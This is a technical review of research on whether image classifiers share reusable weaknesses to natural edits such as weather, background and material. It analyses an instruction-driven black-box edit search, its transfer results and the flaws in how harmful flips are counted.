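# Whether image classifiers share reusable weaknesses to natural changes such as weather, background and material

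## What it means for a weakness to be reusable

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, scores every label on a fixed list, such as "tiger" or "sports car", and returns the label with the highest score. The usual test is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition built around it. The commonly used version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes, more than a million training images and 50,000 validation images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers usually test classifiers on the validation images because the organisers never published the labels of the separate test set.

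Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports a clean accuracy of about 76% for ResNet-50, a common reference network, on photographs much like those it trained on. Accuracy usually falls when there is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training images and the test images. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network that trained on clean, sunny-day pictures and then has to work in the rain.

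It is less clear whether a few recurring changes, such as snow or an unusual background, account for many of these failures across many images and classifiers. Song, Go and Jung (2026) argue in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* that they do, and call this a reusable vulnerability. Assessing that claim first requires defining what kind of change it concerns and what would count as reuse.

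### Three kinds of test

Small pixel perturbations are the oldest of the three. Someone computes a faint pattern against a particular classifier and adds it to a picture, which still looks the same to a person. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed pattern can change a classifier's answer on most photographs. The pattern shifts no pixel value by more than 10, while the largest value in a typical photograph is about 250. The pattern for a network named VGG-19 changed that network's answer on 77.8% of the validation images, and it changed the answers of five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of them. The pattern for GoogLeNet changed that network's answer on 78.9% of the images, but the other networks' answers on only 39% to 46%. These results are a precedent for reuse across both images and models, though with a kind of noise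 that no camera would produce.

Synthetic corruptions do not depend on the classifier. Software degrades a finished photograph by a fixed procedure, using noise, blur, heavy compression or a computed layer of fog. The fog overlays the photograph without changing the scene itself.

Natural changes alter the scene or the object, for example by putting a dog on a beach instead of a lawn, showing a street in a snowstorm, or making a teapot from wood instead of china. Researchers can photograph such cases, render them from 3D models or tell an image editor to produce them. For *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered more than 7 million images in which they controlled the object's pose, size and position, the background and the colour of the light. In one of their two set-ups, they froze eleven pretrained models and trained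 only a simple classifier on top of each. Changing the pose lowered accuracy by 42 points on average, the background by 26, the size by 23, the position by 6 and the lighting colour by 2. Most of the models showed much the same pattern, which makes a shared weakness plausible.

Results from one kind of test only sometimes carry over to another. According to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), robustness to synthetic blur predicts robustness to real blur well, but other experiments found no correlation between the usual synthetic corruptions and natural ones. The result depends heavily on which corruptions the test includes. However, in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) found across more than 100,000 models that a model that generalises better under one shift tends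 to do so under others. This finding concerns which models cope better in general and does not identify any particular change that harms them all.

### Where the idea comes from

One precursor is ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital artefact to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. They wanted to measure average performance under corruptions that are common in photographs, whereas work on pixel perturbations had measured the worst case among small changes. A classifier's score for each corruption is the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. Dividing adjusts for differences in difficulty; they note that fog often hides the object more than a change of brightness does. A second score subtracts each network's error rate on clean images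 before dividing. ResNet-50 is clearly better than AlexNet on the first score (76.7 against 100) but shows almost no progress on the second, because its lower error rate on corrupted images largely reflects a lower error rate on all images.

The same year, Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, replaced the fixed list with a search for weaknesses that are reusable across images. They looked for a short sequence of simple operations, such as raising the contrast or strengthening one colour channel, that would reduce accuracy the most when applied identically to every image in a set. On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, sequences of three operations cut accuracy from 99.3% to about 12%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Song and colleagues also search, but for sentences that instruct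 an image editor, and they start from one photograph at a time.

### Four places to count failures

Let T be an edit instruction, such as "place the scene in heavy fog", that a search found using one image, x, and a source model, F. Let G be another classifier, the target model. A harmful flip is an image that a model labels correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. The claim that a weakness is reusable concerns the share of harmful flips in four settings.

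| | The image where the search found T | New images of the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Source model F | The discovery itself | Instruction transfer |
| Target model G | Image transfer: G receives the same edited picture | Instruction transfer to a new model |

The top left cell covers the search, and the other three are tests. In the bottom left cell, the edited picture stays the same but the model changes. In the right-hand column, only the sentence is reused, and the editor applies it to photographs that were not used in the search.

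Song and colleagues report figures for all four. With a network named Swin as the source, their search succeeded on 89.3% of attempts. Ten other models misclassified the resulting pictures at rates between 36.7% and 62.3%. When the instructions were reused on new images, Swin misclassified 36.7% of the edited pictures and the other models between 31.6% and 58.0%. These are all attack success rates, the share of attempts that end in misclassification, but what counts as an attempt differs among them. In the tests on new images, every edited picture that the model misclassifies counts as a success, so those results are not rates of harmful flips.

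Success in one cell does not imply success in another. Suppose x shows a sailing boat far out at sea, hidden by the fog. Every classifier will fail on that picture, so image transfer looks excellent, yet the same instruction may not cause errors on close-up photographs of boats. Or suppose that most of the foggy pictures in F's training data showed lighthouses, and F now labels any foggy picture "lighthouse". The instruction will then cause errors on many new pictures of boats, but only for F.

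Successful image transfer and successful instruction transfer on F do not show whether the instruction also works on new images with G, which is the bottom right cell. Suppose fog hides the distant boat from every model, but on all other boats it causes errors only in F, because of a quirk of that model. Both kinds of transfer then succeed, yet G still classifies new foggy images correctly. A claim about vision models in general therefore needs a separate measurement in the bottom right cell.

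The rate of harmful flips on new images or models needs a baseline, because some errors would occur without any edit. An average of 40% could also come from a moderate effect in every class or from total failure in a few. The term "reusable weakness" is best reserved for a transformation that causes more harmful flips on new images or new models than errors on unedited images, image damage and general difficulty can explain.

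### Five outcomes for one image

Counting harmful flips requires comparing the same model's outputs on the same image before and after the change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide these pairs of outputs into five non-overlapping outcomes in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*.

| Outcome | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct both times | Right | Right |
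| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong |
| Correction | Wrong | Right |
| Same wrong answer | Wrong | Wrong, same label |
| Different wrong answer | Wrong | Wrong, another label |

Accuracy before the change is the share of images classified correctly both times plus the share of harmful flips. Accuracy afterwards is the share classified correctly both times plus the share of corrections. The loss of accuracy is therefore the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections. The two kinds of repeated error do not affect this loss.

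If a classifier gets 80 of 100 images of one class right before an edit and 55 right after it, the net loss is 25. The number of harmful flips, meaning images that were right before the edit and wrong after it, could be anywhere from 25 to 45. At least 25 of the 80 must have flipped because only 55 images are right afterwards, and no more than 45 can have flipped because only 45 are wrong afterwards.

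| | Fewest harmful flips | Errors before and after unrelated | Most harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct both times | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| Harmful flips | 25 | 36 | 45 |
| Corrections | 0 | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong both times | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Net loss of accuracy | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In the left-hand column, the edit made the classifier misclassify 31% of the images it had previously got right. In the right-hand column, the edit did this to 56% of them and corrected every earlier error, which would be strange but is consistent with the same accuracies before and after the edit. The middle column shows the expected counts if errors after the edit were independent of errors before it. The classifier misclassifies 45% of the edited images in all three columns, so reporting only that figure does not distinguish between them.

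The rate at which labels change is the sum of harmful flips, corrections and switches from one wrong answer to another. Wei and colleagues show that this rate, together with the two accuracies, can still leave one quantity undetermined. The older fooling rates of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also count every changed label, so they include corrections and switches between wrong answers.

Corrections are common enough in practice to matter. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) counted flips for models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. These models are not classifiers, whose rates may differ, but the net change in accuracy is calculated the same way. Under mild alterations on one question set, 1.79% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.74 points, less than half the percentage of answers that became wrong.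 On a harder set, swapping the colour channels made 1.1% of answers wrong and corrected 1.2%, so accuracy rose very slightly even though more than 2% of answers flipped.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger corruption pushed some wrong answers towards the right one while doing greater damage to answers that had been right. It interprets this pattern as instability. That seems a better reading than counting those corrections as robustness, since blurring a picture adds no evidence about what it shows.

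Some well-known tests provide no way to count harmful flips. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and none of them has an original photograph to pair with. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) therefore had to use ordinary validation images of the same 200 classes as its clean baseline, which only allows a comparison of accuracies.

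### Four explanations for one failure rate

Suppose a team reuses an instruction on new images and a new model, and the model misclassifies 45% of the edited pictures. That error rate could come from any of four causes or a mixture of them.

The models may share a specific weakness. For example, many of them may rely on the lawn behind a dog, so that removing the lawn takes away what they were using, while a person would still name the dog at once. Song and colleagues favour this explanation. It predicts that some changes do much more harm than others that are just as visible, and that the same changes do so across models. Ibrahim and colleagues found a contrast between background and lighting colour that fits this prediction. They guess that it arises because developers routinely shift or recolour the pixels of training pictures, which can imitate a change of position or lighting but cannot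 turn an object round or set it in a new place.

The change may also be hard for any observer. Thick fog hides things from people too, so a model's failure in it doesn't reveal a weakness peculiar to models. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, but they did not test any people, and dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's only compares one network with another. Judging the difficulty by eye is also unreliable. Saxena and colleagues found that, averaged over nine models, a faint glass-like blur caused a loss of 8.1 points, while severe darkening caused a loss of only 1.6. Distinguishing a shared weakness from general difficulty requires people's answers on the same edited images.

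Some of the errors were there before the edit. Kisel and colleagues show that ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains many photographs of actual tigers. A classifier that answers "tiger" for one of these is marked wrong. If it gives the same answer after fog is added, it is marked wrong again, and the fog is counted as a successful attack even though it had no effect on the answer. They also estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several ImageNet classes, so a sensible answer can easily differ from the official label. Genuine mistakes on clean images enter the count in the same way. In the example above, up to 20 of the 45 errors could have been there before the edit. Of the four explanations, this is the easiest to check because it needs only the model's answers on the unedited images.

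Last, the edit may have damaged the picture or the object. If an editor changes an object's material, the result may no longer match the label, and then the classifier is right to change its answer. To rule out such edits, Volpi and Murino stated that an ideal observer must give the transformed image the same label as the original, but they admitted that their search did not enforce this condition. They relied instead on simple colour and contrast operations, which seldom turn one object into another. An editor that follows written instructions is not restricted to such operations. Nearly every model will also misclassify a ruined picture, so a high rate of image transfer can indicate damage as easily as a shared weakness.

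## How a search over edit instructions finds failures

Song and colleagues look for harmful edits with a program called Adversarial Scenario Attack, which works on one photograph at a time. The program uses the classifier under test, a language model that accepts images (Gemma 4 E4B), and an image editor (FLUX.2 klein) that changes a picture according to a written instruction. Song and colleagues used the language model and the editor without further training.

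The program has black-box access to the classifier, which means it can read the score for each label but not the classifier's internal workings. Each picture sent to the classifier counts as one query, and the program may make at most 100 queries per photograph. Calls to the language model and the editor do not count towards this limit.

### One round of the search

At the start of a round, the language model receives the photograph, its correct label and a record of earlier attempts. It writes three edit instructions, one for each transformation type (background, weather or atmosphere, and material or colour). The prompt limits the model to changes that an ordinary user might request, and forbids naming another class, replacing the object or damaging the picture. The editor applies each instruction to the original photograph, and the program sends the three results to the classifier.

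For each edited picture the program calculates an attack score:

J(p) = max F_c(x_p) − F_y(x_p), with the maximum taken over every label c other than y

Here p is the edit instruction, x_p is the edited picture, y is the correct label, and F_c is the classifier's score for label c. J is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct one. It is positive when the classifier is wrong, and a value just below zero means the classifier is right by a small margin. The search needs this margin because most early edits leave the answer correct and the program still has to rank them.

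The edit with the highest J wins the round. The program adds all three edits to the record with their scores. In the next round, the language model has to write more specific versions of the winning edit and avoid whatever the two losing edits had in common.

Before the next round, a step called the Greedy Explorer tries combining edits. It starts with the instruction that has the highest J and adds the others one at a time, in descending order of J. After each addition, the editor makes a new picture and the classifier scores it. The program keeps the addition only if J rises. A combined instruction can hold only one edit of each type, so a second weather edit replaces the first. The program then compares the best combined instruction with the new proposals in the next round.

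Whenever J is above zero, the language model compares the original and edited pictures. It checks whether the edited picture is a plausible result of the instruction, whether the main object is still the same, and whether the edit changed only things like background, lighting or surface. If the picture passes, the search ends in success. Otherwise the model records the problem in a sentence and the search continues. A later section covers how reliable such checks are.

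The published algorithm makes this check more important because its greedy step compares only J, so an edit that the check has just rejected can still become the base for later additions. Every later picture must also pass the check, but the search may keep returning to variations on an implausible edit.

### Two rounds with invented scores

The scores below are invented to illustrate the procedure. The photograph shows a rocking chair on a porch, and the strongest wrong label is "park bench" throughout.

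| Query | Edits in the instruction | Score for "rocking chair" | Score for "park bench" | J | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandy beach | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.45 | Loses round 1 |
| 2 | Heavy snowfall | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 | Wins round 1 |
| 3 | Pale wicker | 0.65 | 0.10 | −0.55 | Loses round 1 |
| 4 | Snowfall and beach | 0.42 | 0.30 | −0.12 | Beach kept |
| 5 | Snowfall, beach and wicker | 0.45 | 0.22 | −0.23 | Wicker dropped |
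| 6 | Wooden deck by a lake | 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.35 | Loses round 2 |
| 7 | Blowing snow at dusk | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.20 | Wins round 2 |
| 8 | Weathered grey paint | 0.48 | 0.20 | −0.28 | Loses round 2 |
| 9 | Blowing snow at dusk and beach | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.04 | New snow edit kept |
| 10 | Blowing snow at dusk, beach and grey paint | 0.30 | 0.37 | +0.07 | Misclassified |

Snowfall has the highest J of the first three edits, so the greedy step starts with it. Adding the beach raises J from −0.30 to −0.12, so the program keeps the beach. Adding wicker then lowers J to −0.23, so the program drops it and carries "snowfall and beach" into round 2.

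Because snowfall won, the new weather proposal is a more specific kind of snow. None of the three new edits scores higher than the joined instruction from round 1, so that instruction remains the starting point. Replacing its snow edit with the new one raises J to −0.04, and grey paint then raises J above zero. If the picture passes the plausibility check, the search succeeds after ten queries, without testing the lakeside deck in combination with other edits.

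No single edit in this example changes the classifier's answer. The final instruction even includes the beach, which lost its round. Such a success shows that the combination made the classifier fail on this photograph, but finding out how much the snow contributed would take further tests.

### Results on eight classifiers

Song and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 photographs from a set that researchers often use to compare attacks. The eight classifiers included convolutional networks, transformers and state-space models, which are three designs for processing images. Two had gone through adversarial training, meaning their developers had trained them on images with pixel noise designed to cause errors.

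The attack success rate is the share of photographs for which the search found a misclassified picture that also passed the plausibility check. The query averages cover only successful searches. For comparison, Song and colleagues ran four earlier attacks with the same 100-query limit, and the table shows the most successful one for each classifier.

| Classifier | Success of the edit search | Average queries | Best earlier attack | Its success | Its average queries |
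|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | MCGAttack | 82.6% | 4.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | MCGAttack | 49.4% | 30.0 |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | DIFAttack | 23.9% | 45.8 |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 | MCGAttack | 26.6% | 35.2 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 | MCGAttack | 32.1% | 29.5 |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | MCGAttack | 20.9% | 34.7 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet | 95.9% | 7.8 | MCGAttack | 44.3% | 24.2 |
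| Adversarially trained Inception | 97.7% | 6.1 | MCGAttack | 52.8% | 22.1 |

The first round takes five queries unless one succeeds earlier, and each later round takes six to eight. Successful searches averaged 6 to 14 queries, so most probably ended within three rounds. Failed searches use many more queries. If each one used all 100, the average over all attempts on MambaVision would be about 33 queries for the edit search and about 86 for MCGAttack.

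The search succeeded most often on the two adversarially trained networks, so training on pixel noise gave no visible protection against these edits. It is hard to conclude more, because both networks belong to the older Inception family and this test included no ordinarily trained Inception network for comparison.

Song and colleagues found that between 0.9% and 6.5% of instructions named an ImageNet class despite the ban. ImageNet has classes for scenery, including "seashore", so if an instruction moves a dog to the seashore, the classifier can reasonably answer "seashore". They counted such answers as failed attacks. An instruction that describes waves and sand without using the class name could still lead the classifier to answer "seashore".

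The edit search is also faster than the four earlier attacks. It took 26 seconds per photograph on average, compared with 132 seconds for AdvFlow, the fastest of the four, and 1,052 for MCGAttack. MCGAttack also needed about 19 hours of preparatory training, while the edit search needed none beyond the original training of its language model and editor.

### Photographs that were already misclassified

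The search would easily succeed on a photograph that the classifier gets wrong before any edit. Song and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such photographs, but their percentages suggest they did. A percentage of 1,000 photographs has at most one decimal place, yet the success rate for ConvNeXt is 87.22%. The success rates of all five attacks on ConvNeXt fit a total of 978 photographs. The rates for Swin fit 957, and those for ResNet-50 fit 932. Totals below 1,000 also fit the other three classifiers without adversarial training. The two adversarially trained networks show no such pattern, so the inference is weaker for them.

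The missing photographs would then be the ones each classifier got wrong at the start (2.2% for ConvNeXt, 4.3% for Swin and 6.8% for ResNet-50). These shares are realistic, because *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates of 4.5% for Swin and 5.3% for ResNet-50 on the same set of photographs before any attack. Even if Song and colleagues included photographs that were already misclassified, these could account for only a few percentage points of a success rate near 90%.

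### What the comparison with earlier attacks measures

On every classifier except ResNet-50, the edit search succeeded far more often than the four earlier attacks. On ResNet-50, the gap was about 11 points. This is good evidence that searching over sentences finds misclassified pictures efficiently within 100 queries, but much weaker evidence that classifiers are more vulnerable to natural changes than to pixel noise, because the methods were not equally free to change the pictures.

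Most of the earlier attacks come from research on bounded pixel changes. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023), which introduced MCGAttack, limited the change in each pixel value to 5% of its full range on ImageNet. The edit search can repaint the whole background, which gives it more ways to succeed. Song and colleagues used a network called DINOv2 to measure how closely the attacked pictures resembled the originals. For pictures made to attack Swin, the four earlier attacks had similarity scores between 0.94 and 0.98, and the edit search had 0.78.

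The limit of 100 queries also affects the earlier attacks unequally. The method in *AdvFlow* (2020) uses a generative model of natural images to make its noise follow the structure of the picture. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* tested this method on four networks with up to 10,000 queries, and the method succeeded on 97% to 100% of photographs. The median number of queries was between 200 and 420, so a limit of 100 would have stopped most of those attacks. In Song and colleagues' test, the method succeeded on 3.4% to 22.6% of photographs.

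The 100-query limit explains MCGAttack's results less convincingly. This method develops noise on a stand-in network whose internals are available, then adapts it to the classifier under attack. In its original tests, one version succeeded on at least 97% of photographs with a median of 1 to 21 queries, well below the limit. Those tests used ResNet-50 as the stand-in and attacked four older convolutional networks. Noise learned on a convolutional network probably works less well on newer designs, which would fit MCGAttack's fall from 82.6% on ResNet-50 to 20.9% on MambaVision. If Song and colleagues kept ResNet-50 as the stand-in, MCGAttack also developed its noise on one of the networks it was tested against.

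Song and colleagues also report results for DiffAttack (unrelated to DIFAttack in the table), which has more freedom to change the picture. It alters a photograph through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It also uses the classifier's gradients, which show how each small change to the picture would alter the scores. DiffAttack succeeded on 89.8% of photographs for Swin, 97.6% for ConvNeXt and 88.9% for Vision Mamba, compared with 89.3%, 87.2% and 90.9% for the edit search. The edit search therefore has no large advantage over an attack that can do more than add faint noise, but it did about as well on two of the three classifiers with much less information about them.

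### Which parts of the search matter

Song and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the program. One lacked only the greedy step. The other also lacked the division into transformation types and the feedback about winning and losing edits, and it succeeded least often. Restoring the types and the feedback raised the success rate substantially. The full program succeeded most often and made fewer calls to both the classifier and the language model.

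These tests support the greedy step, because one version differs from the full program only in that step. The value of the feedback is less clear, because Song and colleagues removed it together with the three transformation types. The improvement could come mostly from asking for three different kinds of edit rather than from learning from earlier attempts. This is a serious possibility because successful searches against the adversarially trained Inception network took an average of 6.1 queries, so many probably ended in the first round, before the language model had received any feedback.

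A further test would be to ask the language model for many plausible edits of all three types without showing it any scores. If this worked nearly as well, harmful edits would be common and the search would only be selecting them. A later section covers the chance of success from repeated attempts alone.

### Searches that produce an image

A successful run of Adversarial Scenario Attack yields a misclassified picture and the edit instruction that produced it. The instruction could be tried on other photographs, although the search tested it on only one. Other methods search over something that is meaningful only for a single picture.

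In NatADiff, for example, Collins and colleagues use a diffusion model to turn random noise into an entirely new picture. They choose a true class and a wrong class, such as burger and banana, and steer each step both towards pictures of a burger and towards pictures that match the words "banana and burger". In the later steps, they also use the gradients of a chosen classifier to push the picture towards the answer "banana".

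Collins and colleagues use the mixed prompt because classifiers often rely on cues that merely accompany an object. A classifier that associates sharks with the ocean, for example, may fail on a shark lying on sand. The researchers add visible elements of the wrong class and hope that a person would still give the picture its true label. At each step, they also average the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture. Cropping or rotating an image tends to remove the effect of faint pixel noise, so this averaging makes it harder for the process to succeed through invisible noise alone.

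Each of the three classifiers that supplied gradients misclassified between 96.9% and 99.6% of the new pictures it had guided. None of these errors is a harmful flip, because there is no original photograph. Collins and colleagues also found visible artefacts in pictures made with random wrong classes and a large transformer as the guide, and concluded that these artefacts had inflated the success rate. NatADiff also encourages bringing another class into the scene, which Song and colleagues forbid their language model to do.

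The method in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) starts from a real photograph and uses only whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong. Without scores it cannot calculate J, so the first nine queries in the rocking-chair example would have looked the same. The method adds random noise to an encoded version of the photograph and estimates what the picture would look like after a diffusion model removed the noise. It tries up to 50 noise patterns per pass until one changes the classifier's answer, then adjusts that pattern to bring the result closer to the original. It then runs the full denoising and checks the answer again, and it may repeat the whole process up to five times.

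This search finds a pattern of noise that works for one photograph. Nobody can read the pattern as an instruction such as "add snow" or "change the background", so it offers no rule to try on other photographs. The method in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also offers no such rule. It keeps the written description fixed and searches for a picture that matches it and causes an error, whereas Song and colleagues keep the photograph fixed and vary the words.

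### Searches that produce a rule

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) also uses text to edit photographs, but the classifier does not influence which edits are made. One model writes a caption for a photograph. A language model then changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (from photograph to painting, for example). A diffusion model edits the photograph to match the new caption. Automatic filters discard any caption that alters the labelled object and any picture that does not reflect the change.

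Prabhu and colleagues applied LANCE to 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. The edits lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for ResNet-50, 6.4 for a vision transformer, 4.2 for ConvNeXt and 8.0 for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. These losses are far smaller than the success rates Song and colleagues reported, but much of the difference comes from how the results are measured. LANCE averages over plausible edits, harmful or not, whereas Adversarial Scenario Attack counts a photograph as a success if any of up to 100 attempts works.

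LANCE also includes a control in which Prabhu and colleagues ran the photographs through the diffusion model without changing the captions. Top-label accuracy moved by no more than 0.4 points, so the losses after real edits did not come simply from passing the pictures through the generator. Song and colleagues' main results include no such control for their own editor. In a small study with 15 people and 50 edited pictures, participants found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases.

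LANCE produces a set of test pictures. To find patterns, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes within each class and looked for the groups that changed the classifier's confidence most. ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled" depended on the breed of dog, and in one picture, replacing huskies with schnauzers made it miss the sled. Its confidence in "howler monkey" depended on the background colour. Such a group is a candidate for a reusable rule, but the measure treats a rise in confidence like a fall. Someone would still have to check that the change causes errors on new photographs.

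Volpi and Murino get a rule directly, because they test each chain of colour and contrast operations on a large set of images at once. Ten operations at various strengths give 211 possible steps, which can form about 9.4 million chains of three steps and more than 400 billion chains of five.

Random search and evolutionary search are two ways to look for the chain that lowers accuracy most. Random search draws chains at random and keeps the most harmful one. Evolutionary search starts with ten random chains and favours the more harmful ones when choosing which to combine. It joins the beginning of one chain to the end of another, changes some steps at random and repeats. On the MNIST digits, the most harmful of 10,000 random chains reduced accuracy to 16.0% on average across six trained networks. The most harmful chain from six evolutionary runs of 1,000 chains each reduced it to 12.2%.

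In the random search, many chains did the digit classifier little harm, and fewer than one in a thousand came close to the worst results. A similar baseline would help in judging the feedback in Adversarial Scenario Attack. The approach also lowered accuracy on photographs, though by less. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.4% with random search and to 56.5% with evolutionary search, though the evolutionary result varied a good deal between trained models.

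Volpi and Murino measured these losses on the same images that guided the search. Similar losses on new images are still likely, because each score covered 1,000 digits or the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and a short chain of operations can't easily exploit the quirks of individual images across a set that large. Success on one photograph doesn't provide the same evidence that an edit instruction will work on others. However, chains of colour operations produce a narrower set of changes than edit instructions do, and cannot, for example, move a chair to a beach.

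*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to guess which feature a vision model relies on, such as the setting around a teddy bear. The program generates and edits pictures to test the guess, then states a conclusion in open-ended language. To test this conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of new scenes with and without the suspected feature, and an image generator turns them into pictures. If the vision model's scores do not differ enough between the two groups, the program revises its conclusion and starts another round.

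In the teddy-bear case, the program's first explanation was that the model gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. In the new pictures, the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, so the program narrowed its explanation. It usually stopped after two to four rounds. It also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, a system that locates objects in pictures, relies on crosswalks when it detects pedestrians. These rules describe scores, so a pedestrian away from a crosswalk may get a lower score and still be detected. The program tested the new pictures only on the model under study, so whether each rule applies to other models is unknown.

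## Whether a harmful edit works on other images and other models

Song and colleagues tested image transfer with the edited pictures from their search, and instruction transfer by having the editor apply the same instructions to new photographs. The source models were Swin, ConvNeXt and Vision Mamba. The targets were the eight classifiers from the search experiments plus Inception-v3, Wide ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B.

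### The same pictures on other models

On average, the eleven models misclassified 55.9% of the pictures found on Swin, 56.9% of those found on ConvNeXt and 52.7% of those found on Vision Mamba. Each average includes the source model, which the search had already fooled on about 90% of photographs. The table shows the average for the other ten models.

| Source model | Edit search | DiffAttack | ACA | MCGAttack |
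|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 52.6% | 55.3% | 60.3% | 20.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.8% | 74.2% | 63.4% | 20.9% |
| Vision Mamba | 48.9% | 52.5% | 59.4% | 20.1% |

ACA and DiffAttack both use a generative model and the source model's gradients. The edit search and four earlier attacks instead query the source model for its scores. Of those four, MCGAttack transferred best. The edit search did more than twice as well as MCGAttack and somewhat worse than ACA and DiffAttack. ACA transferred best but changed the pictures much more. Its pictures scored 0.51 to 0.53 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the edit search. DiffAttack's best result, with ConvNeXt as the source model, also had its lowest similarity score (0.63).

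The range of targets is a strength of this test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, which re-tested twelve pixel attacks on 18 models of four types in 2023, found that earlier work had often overestimated transfer because it mainly compared convolutional networks with one another. Song and colleagues' targets include transformers and state-space models, and the edited pictures caused errors in all of them. MambaVision had the lowest error rates, between 30.9% and 40.5%.

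Errors the models would have made without the edit probably explain no more than about five to seven percentage points of the image-transfer rates. AdvFlow provides a rough check because its faint noise hardly alters a picture. The eleven models misclassified only 4.9% of the pictures it made to fool Swin, including any they would have got wrong anyway. *SCA* (2024), which presents another attack of this family, allows a direct check because it lists each model's errors on unattacked pictures, which average 6.8% over ten models.

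However, unedited photographs that some models misclassify can also mislead other models. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, collected ordinary ImageNet photographs that several models had all misclassified, and tested three other models on them. CLIP's accuracy fell from 68.0% on ImageNet as a whole to 11.1% on these photographs, LLaVA's from 79.3% to 41.4%, and MiniGPT-4's from 88.8% to 65.2%. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are chat models that accept pictures, and they only had to choose between the correct label and one wrong label, so LLaVA did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Some photographs are hard or have doubtful labels, and different models tend to fail on the same ones.

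Song and colleagues seem to have started their search from photographs that the source model classified correctly, which excludes the worst of these cases but not the borderline ones. If a photograph shows a small object at an odd angle, almost any edit may cause several models to misclassify it. High image transfer could then be due more to the photograph than to the edit.

The pictures also fool the model they were found on far more often than they fool other models. Swin misclassified 89.3% of the pictures found on Swin, 50.7% of those found on ConvNeXt and 43.8% of those found on Vision Mamba. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, found that part of such a gap appears whenever the model changes at all. They generated pictures from written descriptions and kept those that fooled a ResNet-50. A second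 ResNet-50, trained in the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of those pictures, and a vision transformer failed on 77%. Several models that had first trained on a larger collection failed on 39% to 61%. Wiles and colleagues counted a failure only when the correct label was missing from a model's top three answers, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Song and colleagues'.

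### The same instructions on new photographs

Instruction transfer is the more direct test of a reusable weakness, because only the instruction's wording carries over from the original photograph. Song and colleagues applied the instructions from the earlier search, unchanged, to other photographs of the same class. They used 21,500 ImageNet validation photographs, 50 from each of 430 classes, and tested all eleven models on the edited images.

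For each pair of source and target, they counted the edited photographs that the target misclassified and divided by 21,500. If the search had found no successful instruction for a class, all 50 of its photographs counted as unsuccessful attacks. The reported rate R is therefore a product:

R = c × (h + w)

Here c is the share of classes that have an instruction. Within those classes, h is the share of photographs with a harmful flip, and w is the share that the target gets wrong both before and after the edit. A claim about reusable weaknesses concerns h, but Song and colleagues report only R.

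They also ran the test with the two reduced versions of their program. The table shows R averaged over the eleven targets.

| Source model | No edit types, feedback or joining of edits | No joining of edits | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 31.1% | 35.3% | 43.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 31.3% | 37.4% | 43.8% |
| Vision Mamba | 26.7% | 35.5% | 41.8% |

Song and colleagues interpret the improvement from left to right as evidence that a structured search finds patterns that carry over to unseen photographs.

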